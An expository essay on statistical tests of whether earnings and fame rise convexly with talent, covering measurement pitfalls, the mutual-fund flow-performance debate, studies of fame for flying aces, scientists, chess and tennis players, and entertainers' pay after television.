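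A log-linear fit of earnings on quality, ln w = a + bq, can't test convexity, because it implies w = exp(a + bq), which is convex for any b other than zero. If five people of quality 1 to 5 earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the payoff is linear. The log-linear fit still explains 95% of the variance in the logarithm of their earnings, but its fitted earnings, about 12, 18, 26, 39 and 57, are convex. With a squared term, cq², added to the equation, the fitted payoff is convex only where 2c + (b + 2cq)² is positive, so the fit can show that a payoff isn't convex.

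### Breaks and free-form curves

Another approach fits one straight line below some level of quality and another above it. The payoff bends upwards if the upper line has the larger slope. The researcher has to test the difference between the slopes directly, because the upper slope can be statistically significant and the lower one not, even when the true slopes are equal.

The result depends on where the researcher places the break. Trying five breaks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if the trials were independent. *Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014), a blog post about how well people learn a second language at different ages, points out that the true chance is lower because every trial uses the same data, and suggests estimating it by simulation. One way is to generate thousands of data sets from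 a straight line, search each for its best break, and count how often the bend is at least as sharp as the one in the real data.

Nonparametric tests don't assume a formula for the curve. One kind takes every set of three people and checks whether the middle one's reward lies below the straight line joining the other two. If the payoff is linear and luck is symmetric, this should happen half the time. A hundred people give 161,700 sets of three, but each person appears in 4,851 of them, so the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 161,700 independent sets.

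Skewed luck can make a straight payoff look convex in this test. If luck follows an exponential distribution and the middle person is halfway between the other two in quality, her reward falls below the line joining theirs 56% of the time even when the payoff is straight. Incomes usually have this kind of skew. Averaging the distances from the line, instead of counting how often rewards fall below it, removes the bias, but then a few enormous incomes can determine the result.

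Some other tests assume the curve is convex and check whether the data contradict that assumption. A small sample rarely will, even if the assumption is false, so passing such a test is weak evidence of convexity. Data are also scarcest at the top of the quality range, which is usually the part in dispute. Among 1,000 people with normally distributed quality, about 23 are more than two standard deviations above the mean, and only one or two are more than three above.

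### Errors in measuring quality

Suppose true quality, q, is normal with a mean of zero, and the measured score, m, equals q plus an independent normal error. The score's reliability, λ, is the share of its variance that comes from true quality. Given a score of m, expected quality is λm, and expected squared quality is λ²m² plus a constant. If the true payoff is a + bq + cq², a regression of the payoff on the score and its square therefore has a linear coefficient of λb and a squared coefficient of λ²c.

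If quality scores have a reliability of 0.5, the estimated slope falls to half its true size and the squared coefficient to a quarter. Because random error shrinks the estimated curvature more than the slope, a straight-line fit to noisy scores is weak evidence that the payoff is linear. A researcher who knows the reliability, λ, can correct the squared coefficient by dividing it by λ², but this increases its uncertainty by the same factor.

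Error can also create curvature if quality isn't normally distributed. When quality has longer tails than the error, differences between scores are mostly noise in the middle of the range but mostly real at the top. Suppose quality follows a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and the error is normal with the same variance. A linear payoff with a slope of 1 then appears to have a slope of 0.36 in the middle and close to 1 at the top.

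### Who gets into the sample

Studies of famous people often start from a list of them. In the next example, everyone earns $10,000 per unit of quality, plus a luck term with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10,000. A magazine lists only people who earn more than $100,000.

| Quality | Average earnings of everyone | Average earnings of those on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $80,000 | $104,000 |
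| 9 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $108,000 |
| 11 | $110,000 | $113,000 |
| 12 | $120,000 | $121,000 |

The real payoff is linear, but it looks convex on the list. People of quality 8 got onto the list only by being very lucky, so their earnings there are almost as high as those of people of quality 9.

Studying only winners can also hide real convexity. In the earlier example, painters' average earnings were convex in quality because only the best two grades ever won the jury's prize. Among prizewinners only, painters of quality 4 earn 90 and painters of quality 5 earn 100, and this difference of 10 is the same as between the lowest grades.

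### Awards that change the measure

Citations and critics' opinions are common measures of quality, but recognition affects both, which can make a convex payoff look closer to linear. Suppose recognition is 1, 4, 9 and 16 at true qualities 1 to 4, and a citation index equals true quality plus half of recognition, giving 1.5, 4, 7.5 and 12. The recognition gained per additional unit of true quality rises from 3 to 7 across the range, but the recognition gained per additional index point rises only from 1.2 to about 1.6. Most of the convexity therefore disappears when the index is used to measure quality.

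Feedback can also make a payoff look convex when it isn't. Suppose critics are impressed by fame and score Southtown's five equally good painters from 1 to 5 in order of income. Southtown's data are then identical to Midtown's, where the payoff really was convex, so no statistical test could tell the towns apart. A researcher would need scores from before the painters became famous, or from critics who didn't know whose work they were looking at.

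### Extreme cases and jumps

In a hypothetical example, nine salespeople have qualities from 1 to 9. Eight of them earn $10,000 per unit of quality, and the best earns $300,000 instead of $90,000. A regression of earnings on quality and quality squared gives a strongly convex curve, with a slope of about $75,000 per unit at the top. The curve also falls as quality rises from 1 to about 3, although actual earnings rise over that range. Without the top salesperson, the coefficient on the squared term is zero.

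Dropping the top earner from the data may be a mistake, since a superstar market is supposed to produce people like her. But her income alone could reflect either a steep curve or a lucky year. It would help to check whether the second and third best also earn more than a straight line predicts, or whether the top earner in another year does.

A jump in the payoff can look like curvature in the same way. Suppose all nine now earn $10,000 per unit of quality, and the best two also get a $100,000 bonus. The coefficient on quality squared is about +$3,800. If the best seven get the bonus instead, it is about −$3,800. Both payoffs consist of two parallel straight lines, and the sign depends only on whether the cutoff is above or below the middle. A regression that allows for a jump at the known cutoff would find no curvature in either case. A near-miss comparison measures the jump, which is the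 effect of winning.

### Do investors reward fund managers convexly?

The longest argument over whether a payoff is convex concerns mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. They usually charge a percentage of the assets as a yearly fee, so a fund that attracts more money earns more. Convexity should be easy to test here because past returns are public and have natural units.

In *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows* (1998), Sirri and Tufano studied 690 American stock funds from 1971 to 1990. They measured the reward as growth from new money. A fund that starts the year with $100 million, earns 10% and ends with $130 million has attracted $20 million, so its flow is 20%. They ranked each fund from 0 to 1 against others with the same objective, then estimated how steeply flow rose with rank in the bottom fifth, the middle three fifths and the top fifth.

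The slopes were −0.035 in the bottom fifth, 0.170 in the middle and 1.633 in the top fifth. Moving up ten percentiles went with no extra growth at the bottom, under 2 percentage points in the middle and about 16 at the top. When Sirri and Tufano estimated all five fifths separately, the top slope differed significantly from each of the others, but the other four did not differ significantly from one another. This is evidence of one sharp bend near the 80th percentile rather than a slope that keeps rising.

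Their database had dropped most funds that closed, so it might have been missing the worst performers, which investors had fled. For 1987 to 1990 they also had the records of 58 dead funds, and they gave each of these a flow of −100% in its final year. They still found that investors responded much more strongly at the top than at the bottom.

Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, used a more flexible, semiparametric model, which imposes no formula on the part of the relation whose shape is in question. They estimated the shape for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992, then asked how it affected managers' risk-taking. Later writers often cite the two papers together as evidence of convexity, though some read Chevalier and Ellison's curve as also steep at the bottom.

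There are good reasons to expect some convexity in how flows into a fund respond to its past returns. Anyone can buy into a fund that did well, but only existing investors can leave one that did badly, and they can't withdraw more than it holds. Lynch and Musto (2003), in *How Investors Interpret Past Fund Returns*, start by observing that investors seem to draw roughly the same conclusion about a fund's future from any return below some level.

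### The case for a straight line

Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, agreed that percentage growth looks convex in performance, but argued that the method produces this shape. When young, small funds ("hot" funds) do well, they gain more new money in percentage terms than old or large funds ("cold" funds) do. Even if the payoff were linear within each group, combining the groups could produce a curve.

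The table gives an invented case.

| Return compared with average | Growth of cold funds | Growth of hot funds | Hot funds' share of the sample | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 5% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 points above | 10% | 40% | 50% | 25% |

Within each group, growth rises in a straight line with performance, but the average across groups rises by 8 points and then by 17. The average curves only because the share of hot funds changes with performance. This could happen if hot funds have more volatile returns and so appear more often at both ends of the ranking.

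Spiegel and Zhang also objected to measuring the reward as a percentage of a fund's own size. In their example, one fund has $100 and another $10, and the better performer grows by 10%. The industry then attracts $10 if the large fund does better and $1 if the small one does. They found little sign that total flows depend on whether large or small funds do better. They instead measured the change in each fund's share of the industry's money and found no convexity. They concluded that the relation between flows and returns is linear and that the belief in convexity came solely from misspecified models.

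Later work supports the premise that funds differ. Van Binsbergen, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Capital Allocation and the Market for Mutual Funds*, found that flows respond less to performance in funds whose returns fall more as the fund grows.

### The replies

Yadav and Covachev (2017), in *On the relation between flows and performance in the mutual fund industry*, used actual monthly purchases and withdrawals for American funds from 2000 to 2013, whereas most earlier studies inferred net flow from changes in fund size. They divided funds into thirds by performance. With flow measured as percentage growth, the slope of flow against performance was 2.5 in the bottom third, 0.4 in the middle and 4.8 at the top. The curve is therefore concave from low to middling performance and convex from middling to high. Withdrawals explain much of the steep slope at the bottom, and new purchases explain nearly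 all of the steep slope at the top.

They found the same steep, flat, steep pattern when they analysed hot and cold funds separately, which is direct evidence that pooling doesn't fully explain it. The pattern also appeared in every year and every investment style. A squared term would have hidden this pattern. Their quadratic fit implied that purchases fell as performance improved among roughly the worst fifth of funds, which they said happened because a quadratic can't bend both ways.

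Yadav and Covachev also found a nonlinear relation between performance and flows when they used Spiegel and Zhang's market-share measure. They argued that this was inevitable because the change in a fund's market share is a linear function of its percentage growth. That is true for any single fund, but the multiplier is the fund's previous share, which differs between funds. Growth of 10% changes a $100 fund's share ten times as much as a $10 fund's. The two measures therefore weight large and small funds differently, and if those funds respond differently to performance, the relation needn't have the same shape under both measures.

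Another difficulty is that Sirri and Tufano, like Yadav and Covachev, estimated these slopes on percentile ranks rather than on returns. If returns follow a normal curve, ranking shrinks the gaps among the highest and lowest returns, so a payoff that is straight in returns looks steep at both ends and flatter in the middle when plotted against rank. The table compares the estimated slopes with those that a payoff straight in returns would give, each as a multiple of the middle slope.

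| | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in normal returns, fifths at each end | 2.7 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Sirri and Tufano, percentage growth | −0.2 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Straight line in normal returns, thirds | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Yadav and Covachev, percentage growth | 5.6 | 1 | 10.8 |
| Yadav and Covachev, market share with all controls | 1.3 | 1 | 2.6 |

Using ranks instead of returns can't by itself explain Sirri and Tufano's result, because it would make the slope steep at the bottom, where they found it flat. It also doesn't explain the size of Yadav and Covachev's slopes in percentage growth. In the market-share regression, however, the slope at the top is about as steep as a straight line in returns would make it, and only the slope at the bottom is somewhat too weak. The comparison is rough because real returns aren't exactly normal, but it makes Spiegel and Zhang's straight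 line more plausible than the reply suggests.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *A U‐Shaped Flow–Performance Sensitivity Across the Globe*, Broman and Lovelace found in a worldwide sample that fund flows respond more to performance at the bottom and the top than in the middle. The U shape describes the slope of the flow–performance curve, not the flow itself. This held for quarterly and yearly returns, while three-year returns gave the conventional convex curve. They ruled out differences between funds as the cause, and favor the explanation that investors in a failing fund have a reason to get out before the others do.

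The payoff also seems to have changed over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) reports that flows became less sensitive to high performance after 2000, which made the relation between performance and flows less convex. Lesmeister, Limbach and colleagues (2022), in *Indexing and the Performance-Flow Relation of Actively Managed Mutual Funds*, link a similar change to index funds, which track a market. Using data on 11,928 funds worldwide from 1995 to 2018, they found that where index funds had gained market share, investors responded less to high returns and more to poor ones, which made the relation more nearly linear.

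Lesmeister and colleagues base their explanation on how hard it is to research a fund. Investors who find research hard look only at funds with spectacular returns, which steepens the top of the curve. Once they can buy a cheap index fund without doing any research, they stop chasing the top performers. The paper also cites 2019 work by Dannhauser and Pontiff, who noted that convexity appeared to have vanished among American share funds in recent years.

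There is fairly strong evidence that funds' percentage growth was convex in performance in the 1970s and 1980s. For later decades, the shape depends on the measure of reward, the period over which investors judge returns, and how much competition the funds face. Even the evidence from the 1970s and 1980s concerns rewards for the previous year's returns. Because those returns are partly luck, they are such an unreliable measure of a manager's skill that the payoff to skill could have quite a different shape.

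### A checklist for claims of convexity

- Does the quality score have units that someone could defend without looking at the rewards? If it is a rank or a mark out of ten, try other reasonable scales and see whether the bend survives.
- Did the study estimate a change in slope, or only an elasticity above one? A log-linear fit counts for nothing on this point.
- Does the sample include people who failed, quit or never won?
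- Did anyone measure quality before the recognition arrived, or without knowing who had received it?
- How reliable is the score? With a reliability of 0.5, three quarters of the squared coefficient is missing.
- Does the bend remain without the top few people, and after allowing for a jump at any prize or cutoff?
- Is the curve convex within each group, or only when the researcher pools groups that have different slopes?

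## Measurements of fame against achievement

Rosen gave the number of aircraft a fighter pilot shoots down as one example of a cardinal measure of talent. In *Theory of Aces*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2006) plotted fame against this measure. They counted the web pages that Google found in 2003 for each of the 392 German aces (pilots with at least five victories) of the First World War. Many aces had namesakes, so the researchers filtered the results with words such as "pilot" and "Fokker" and checked many of them by eye.

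### The German aces

On average, fame grew as exp(0.074 × victories), doubling about every nine victories. Manfred von Richthofen, the Red Baron, had 80 victories and 4,720 pages. He accounted for 1.6% of the aircraft the aces shot down and 27% of their fame. The 60 men with only five victories accounted for 5.9% of the aircraft and 2.6% of the fame.

An exponential curve is convex throughout, because its slope rises with its height. But fame grows more than proportionally with victories only above 13.5 victories, where the curve's elasticity, 0.074 times the number of victories, exceeds 1.

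| Victories | Fame on the curve (five victories = 1) | Effect of the last doubling of victories | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 times | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.1 times | 1.5 |
| 40 | 13 | 4.4 times | 3.0 |
| 80 | 257 | 19 times | 5.9 |

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2008) show in a second paper, *Theory of aces*, that 277 of the 392 aces had 13 victories or fewer. On this curve, fame therefore rose less than in proportion to victories for about seven aces in ten.

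The main evidence for an exponential relationship is that victories correlated at 0.72 with the logarithm of fame but only 0.48 with fame itself. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because taking logarithms also reduces the influence of a few enormous values, whatever the shape of the curve. The victory counts allow a better check. The table shows what three curves would imply if luck multiplied each man's fame by a lognormal factor with just enough variation to produce the 0.72 correlation.

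| Fame is | Correlation of victories with fame | Average fame of aces with 6 to 62 victories (those with five = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to victories | 0.74 | 2.8 |
| Exponential, as fitted | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Proportional to victories squared | 0.50 | 11.9 |
| Actual | 0.48 | 4.9 |

A proportional curve fits the correlation badly, and a square law does not fit the averages. The exponential fits best overall, though some other convex curve might fit as well. This comparison depends heavily on Richthofen, since nobody else in the data had more than 62 victories.

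Some of the aces' fame had nothing to do with shooting down aircraft. Hermann Göring, later a leading Nazi, was the second most famous ace but only about sixtieth by victories. Among the 33 aces who had books written about them, page counts had a correlation of 0.985 with the number of books, another measure of fame. One man with far more of both could account for much of this correlation.

### How word of mouth could produce the curve

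Simkin and Roychowdhury explain the exponential with a model of how people hear about a pilot. Let F be the number of mentions of him in circulation and A his number of victories. People come across him at a rate proportional to F, and each encounter produces a new mention with a probability proportional to A. Average fame then grows according to

dF/dt = νAF

where ν covers everything else that affects how fast talk spreads. Starting from one mention, the solution is

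F = exp(νtA)

At any time t, fame is an exponential function of achievement, and the fitted coefficient of 0.074 equals νt. The engineers counted pages about 85 years after the aces stopped fighting, so t is about 85. This implies that mentions of a pilot with 80 victories would double every ten years, and those of a pilot with 10 victories every eighty. The model combines cumulative advantage with a difference in quality, as in the earlier case of two papers that attract citations at different speeds.

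The model also predicts how much luck affects fame. Luck matters most early, when one chance conversation can double a man's fame. Among pilots with equal victories, about one in ten would have less than a tenth of the average fame, but only about one in 20,000 would have more than ten times the average. A pilot's obscurity is therefore weak evidence that he achieved little, though great fame is fairly good evidence of high achievement.

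The number of aces with A victories falls off as exp(−0.083A), while fame, F, grows as exp(0.074A). Together these imply a power law in which the density of fame falls as F to the power −(1 + 0.083/0.074), or about −2.1. Simkin and Roychowdhury measured an exponent of −1.9.

The convexity of fame depends on the assumption that each encounter succeeds in proportion to A, as well as on word of mouth. If the chance rose with the logarithm of A instead, the same equation would give F = A^(νt), which is a straight line when νt = 1. The model also needs an unlimited supply of people who haven't heard of the pilot. Under the model, the curve should steepen with time, and the coefficient should have been 0.037 halfway through the 85 years. A stronger test would compare fame at different dates, because a single count of web pages in 2003 can't show whether the curve steepened.

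### Scientists and their papers

In *How Famous is a Scientist?*, Bagrow, Rozenfeld and colleagues (2004) found a different result for physicists. They randomly selected 449 researchers who had posted condensed-matter physics papers on an online archive, and compared each person's number of papers with the number of web pages that mentioned both their name and the field. Fame rose with the number of papers to the power 0.97 ± 0.04, which is almost linear, with about 25 web pages per paper. The power curve explained 51% of the variance, while an exponential curve explained 33%.

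Bagrow and colleagues suggest that fame differs between flying aces and scientists because of who writes about them. The general public writes about aces, so an ace's fame can generate more fame. Other scientists write most of the pages about a scientist, and they do so when they use that scientist's work. If each paper brings a fixed number of mentions, fame grows linearly with the number of papers.

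That explanation is plausible, but the design of the study also makes a linear result more likely. A search that requires the words "condensed matter" or "statistical physics" will find professional pages, including lists of the papers. The study also left out the few scientists known to everyone, such as Einstein with 1,660,000 pages, and any convexity would be easiest to see among them.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2013), in *A mathematical theory of fame*, replied that the number of papers doesn't measure achievement. Their example was the Bogdanoff affair, in which respectable journals published papers that the two described as an incoherent stream of buzzwords. They also rejected citation counts, because authors often copy references from other papers. The objection is sound, since fame could be linear in papers and still be convex in contribution to physics if great physicists don't write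 many more papers than good ones. But they offered no measure of contribution, so their reply gives no evidence that fame grows exponentially with achievement.

Newer studies use Twitter, where scientists' popularity has even less to do with their standing. In *The Kardashian index*, a half-joking study of 40 scientists, Hall (2014) found that followers rose with citations to the power 0.32. On that curve, ten times the citations go with only about twice the followers, so the payoff is concave. Hall admits that he did not use a proper random method to choose the 40. In *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) linked the accounts of 99,274 academics to their publications and found a correlation of just 0.09 between citations and followers. Such a low correlation is little evidence of whether the payoff is concave or convex, and citations are themselves a form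 of recognition. But it suggests that the wider public's attention to scientists depends mostly on other things, such as how much they try to attract it.

The choice of fame measure can also change the shape of the curve. Ramirez and Hagen (2018), in *The quantitative measure and statistical distribution of fame*, asked 50 students which of two recently dead celebrities they knew more about, over many pairs drawn from a list of 20. They turned the answers into a score for each celebrity and compared the scores with counts from the internet. The number of edits to a person's Wikipedia page tracked the scores best, with a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms. The slope relating Google page counts to the scores was indistinguishable from zero. Across a larger group, the number of news items rose with roughly the square of the number of Wikipedia edits. If fame rose linearly with achievement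 when measured by edits, it would therefore be convex when measured by news items.

### Chess players

In *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015), Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that critics could call their general claim shaky while it rested on the aces alone. They added 371 international masters and grandmasters born between 1901 and 1943. As a measure of merit, M, they used each player's Elo rating to calculate the average score the player could expect against a randomly chosen member of the group. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.85. Its correlation was 0.38 with fame and 0.61 with log fame, and the best exponential fit was

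F = 107 exp(8.68M)

An exponential fit is convex whatever the data look like, so the better evidence for convexity is that a straight line fits poorly. A linear fit of fame against rating predicted a negative number of web pages for players rated below 2404, although every player had at least 67. Its typical error was also 40 times as large at some ratings as at others, whereas the exponential fit's error in log fame varied only twofold.

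Fame is a convex function of chess ability whether ability is measured by Elo rating or by strength, an alternative scale. Fame doubles about every 61 Elo points and strength doubles every 120, so fame rises with about the square of strength.

The study compares two world champions, Mikhail Botvinnik and Bobby Fischer. Botvinnik's merit of 0.80 was only 6% below Fischer's 0.85, but Fischer had seven times as many pages. Merit explains little of this gap, since on the fitted curve a difference of 0.05 multiplies fame by only about 1.5. The curve predicts around 170,000 pages for Fischer, but he had 1,260,000.

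Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015), in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies*, fitted exponential curves relating fame to achievement for 56 racing drivers, 52 tennis players, 19 swimmers and 30 chess players. The curves explained between 34% and 74% of the variance in fame, depending on the sport and the measure of fame. Yu and colleagues chose the exponential because fame can't be negative and didn't test it against a straight line. They also included only people with Wikipedia pages in more than 25 languages, so everyone in the sample was famous. Their results support a link between fame and achievement but don't establish its shape.

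### Tennis players

Tennis offers far more data, because players' results and public interest in them both change from week to week. Yucesoy and Barabási (2015), in *Untangling Performance from Success*, followed visits to the Wikipedia pages of all ranked male professionals from 2008 to 2015. Their formula for visits during a tournament is

W = a(Y/r)Vn·exp(d) + c(Y/r)

Here r is the player's rank, Y the number of years he has been a professional, V the ranking points available to the winner, and n the number of matches he plays. The term d measures the boost from a better-ranked opponent as the difference between their ranks divided by the player's rank, and is zero if he meets nobody ranked above him. When the world number four meets the number one, d is ¾, which roughly doubles the first term. The constants a and c are the same for everyone.

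The formula explained 60% of the variation in visits. A version that added the influences explained 31%, so they seem to multiply one another. This comparison is fairer than the one between fame and log fame because both versions predict the same quantity. Yucesoy and Barabási also estimated the constants from only the first two years of data and predicted the next five years reasonably well.

When a player isn't competing, only the last term remains, so if careers are equally long, the world number one gets twice as many visits as the number two and 100 times as many as the number 100. Visits are steeply convex in rank, but rank doesn't measure how much better one player is than another. If each extra unit of skill cuts the number of better players to a tenth, 1/r rises tenfold with each unit and fame is exponential in skill, as with the aces. Fame would be linear in skill only if the number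 one were twice as skilled as the number two and ten times as skilled as the number ten. Few people who watch tennis would believe that, so fame is probably convex in skill too.

The formula doesn't separate quality from the effect of winning, though. A player who wins a close semi-final by luck plays another match, often against a higher-ranked opponent, and both the extra match and the opponent's rank raise his visits. He also collects ranking points, which keep his visits higher afterwards. Part of the curve is therefore due to winning itself, and two equally good players could end up far apart on it.

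### Does achievement measure skill?

A fighter pilot's victory count doesn't necessarily show how skilled he was. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2008) asked how much of it was luck, using a list of 2,894 German fighter pilots with 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats. They counted a pilot as defeated if he was killed or captured. On average, pilots lost 10.7% of decisive fights. If all the pilots had been equally skilled, each would have had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 fights in a row, but the chance that at least one of the 2,894 would do so was 29%.

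The pilots weren't all equally good. They lost about 25% of first fights but only 7% of fifth fights, and the rate of defeat levelled off after about ten fights. Either the weaker pilots had already been defeated or the survivors had learned. Assuming that nobody learned, Simkin and Roychowdhury worked out the distribution of skill that best fitted these figures. They estimated Richthofen's most likely rate of defeat at 2.5%, which put him in roughly the top quarter of pilots, and concluded that victories, and hence fame, were mostly due to chance.

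That estimate is weaker evidence against Richthofen's skill than it seems. Someone with a true defeat rate of 1% would win 80 fights in a row 45% of the time, against 13% for someone with a rate of 2.5%. His record alone fits an exceptional pilot better, but the method places him lower because such pilots appear to be rare. If the question is how good a pilot was, learned skill counts as well as innate skill. The defeat rate also doesn't measure a talent for finding opponents.

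The victory count is a poor guide to any one pilot's skill, and it exaggerates differences in skill. If a pilot fights until he loses, a 10% chance of losing each fight gives an average of 9 victories, 5% gives 19 and 2.5% gives 39. Victories are therefore convex in the chance of winning a fight, and fame is convex in victories. Average fame could rise even more steeply with skill than with victories, while luck could still decide which of the good pilots became famous.

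*The Paradox of Talent* (Zappalà, Biondo and colleagues, 2023) simulates men's tennis tournaments with a model in which each player's performance on a point is a weighted average of talent and chance. The simulation best matched the results from 2010 to 2019 when talent had a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3. That figure depends on the assumption that chance varies two and a half times as much as talent. It also applies to a single point, and a small edge on each point can still make the better player a strong favourite over a whole match. Among the top players, however, talent differs so little that chance can decide who wins, and the ranking points for winning rise steeply with each round.

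This problem affects Elo ratings less because they draw on many games, and a chess player who loses can play again. The chess study is therefore better evidence than the data on aces that fame is convex in skill, even though the chess correlations are lower.

### From fame back to achievement

Simkin and Roychowdhury went on to run the curve backwards. *Estimating achievement from fame* (2009) sets out the idea that the exponential holds in every profession, so that the logarithm of fame measures achievement. Their 2013 paper applies it to 45 physicists who won Nobel prizes before the Second World War. If F = C exp(βA), then

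A = ln(F/C)/β

Comparing two physicists cancels out β but leaves C unknown. They set C equal to the fame of the least famous laureate, Nils Dalén, who invented an automatic valve for gas lights. This gives Dalén an achievement of zero. Paul Dirac had 255,000 pages and Einstein 22.7 million, about 89 times as many, but the formula puts Dirac's achievement at 47% of Einstein's.

The 47% is a lower bound, and it depends heavily on C. If C were a tenth of Dalén's fame, Dirac's figure would rise to 59%. Simkin and Roychowdhury found that 95% of their estimates for the aces lay between 0.43 and 2.4 times the true number of victories. They had fitted the curve to those same victories, so this error range needn't hold for physicists.

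They compare their estimates with the physicist Lev Landau's ranking of his colleagues on a logarithmic scale, which implies that Einstein contributed about 3.2 times as much as Dirac. The exponential gives a ratio of 2.1, far closer to Landau's than the ratio of the two men's fame, which is 89. But if fame rose with the fourth power of achievement, the ratio would be 3.1, which is closer still. If one trusts his scale, Landau's opinion is some evidence that physicists' fame is strongly convex in achievement, but it doesn't favour the exponential over other convex curves.

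The rest of the argument is circular. Testing the exponential in physics would require a measure of achievement that doesn't come from fame, but this method calculates achievement from fame by assuming the exponential. A different assumed curve would give different estimates of achievement, and those would fit that curve perfectly too.

In *Estimating the Economics Nobel Prize Laureates' Achievement from their Fame*, Claes and De Ceuster (2012) applied the same method to economics and acknowledged that it treats the exponential relation between fame and achievement as true by definition. Paul Krugman, who also wrote a column for the *New York Times*, came first. Trygve Haavelmo, who helped to found modern econometrics, had the fewest pages, so his estimated achievement was zero. Claes and De Ceuster suggest that this result is probably unfair to him.

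## Measurements of earnings against talent

Showing that markets pay convexly for talent requires comparing talent with earnings. A convex fame curve isn't enough, because fame can spread without anyone paying for it.

### Singers' voices and record sales

Hamlen (1991), in *Superstardom in Popular Music*, tested Rosen's theory using data on 115 singers from 1955 to 1987. He measured talent by the harmonic content of the voice, which the technical literature uses to capture its depth and richness. He related record sales to this measure, controlling for factors such as sex, race, the year of a singer's first release and whether they wrote their own songs.

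The elasticity of sales with respect to voice quality was reliably above zero but below one. Better voices sold more records, but a voice that was 10% better sold less than 10% more. Hamlen therefore found none of the magnification that Rosen's theory predicts. If the elasticity is the same at every level of quality, the sales curve is concave.

Harmonic content has physical units, so it is a cardinal measure of sound, though it may not be one of what listeners value. Schulze objects that charm, lyrics and the stage show also matter, and cites Bob Dylan as a star whose fame doesn't rest on a harmonious voice. If voice is only a rough guide to overall talent, Hamlen's estimate could be well below the true elasticity of sales with respect to talent. His result is good evidence that small differences in voice don't make superstars, but weak evidence on whether small differences in talent do.

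In a second study in 1994, Hamlen counted hit singles and hit albums. Voice quality mattered less for albums than for singles, and album buyers seemed to treat a singer's success with singles as a sign of quality. This fits MacDonald's model, in which audiences learn about talent from an artist's track record.

A singer's income also differs from record sales. *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005) quotes the drummer Jacob Slichter on how a typical recording contract works. The company lends the band the cost of making an album, which can easily reach $250,000, and recovers the loan from the band's share of sales, perhaps 50 cents to $1 per CD. At $1 per CD, a band that owes $250,000 gets no royalties from its first 250,000 sales. It gets $50,000 if it sells 300,000 copies and $350,000 if it sells 600,000, which is seven times the royalties for twice the sales. Royalties could therefore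 be convex in voice quality even if sales aren't.

### Concert revenue

Successful bands earn most of their money from concerts. Connolly and Krueger report that the 35 highest-earning acts that toured in 2002 made 7.5 times as much from touring as from recordings.

The top 1% of artists increased their share of concert revenue from 26% in 1982 to 56% in 2003, according to figures from Connolly and Krueger quoted in Econlib (2007). Krueger's explanation for the growing concentration, in Princeton University's *Economist Alan Krueger examines pricing of concert tickets* (2002), was close to Rosen's. He argued that audio equipment had become so cheap that the best musicians could sell to billions of people, and that being well known increases demand for a musician's concerts.

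These shares measure only how skewed earnings are. Econlib also counted ten acts from the baby boomers' teenage years among the top fifteen tours of 2002. Those acts may have been better than their younger rivals, but they also had decades to become familiar to audiences, and familiarity is what matters in Adler's model.

Concert ticket prices may have risen for reasons unrelated to talent. *The Economics of Real Superstars* (Krueger, 2005) reports that the average price rose by 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose by 17% and ticket sales fell. Krueger considered five explanations, including growing superstar effects, and tentatively favoured file sharing and CD copying. Bands had a reason to keep ticket prices low when larger audiences bought more albums, but that reason weakened once fans could copy the music.

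### What television did to entertainers' pay

A direct test of Rosen's theory would need a credible cardinal measure of talent. Koenig (2021) avoided the need for one in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* by studying how pay changed when the market suddenly grew.

Before television, a successful American entertainer typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. Early television stations had to film most shows live and close to their antennas, so each new station gave local performers a much larger audience. The government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places got stations first. Koenig compared 722 local labour markets before and after stations opened, using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

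| Position in the national pay distribution | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, though the true effect could be zero |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

In places without a television station, about 4% of entertainers were in the national top 1%, and having a station raised that share by about 4 percentage points. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a television signal. Some of those areas had no station of their own, so their performers faced the new competition without getting the larger audience.

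Three checks make it unlikely that places that got stations were growing richer anyway. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. The places that narrowly missed out on stations had no similar rise in top pay. Pay also did not rise among doctors, engineers and managers in places that did get stations. The effect on local entertainers disappeared after videotape arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centres.

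Koenig illustrates this with Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and became a local star on a Los Angeles station. Pandit failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s his market had changed, though his talent presumably hadn't changed much, and he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at events such as mall openings.

In the study, the best-paid entertainers gained most, those just below them gained less, and those in the middle lost. If television did not change how entertainers ranked in talent, then pay became more convex on any scale of talent.

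The evidence is mixed on whether television preserved the ranking of earners. Koenig traced the television stars of 1950 in the 1940 census and found that about 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners, while under 5% had been in the bottom tenth. He concludes that television didn't cause major leapfrogging in the earnings ranking. But the other 40% or so came from outside the top tenth, so television also changed who was at the top. Migration explains at most a quarter of television's effect.

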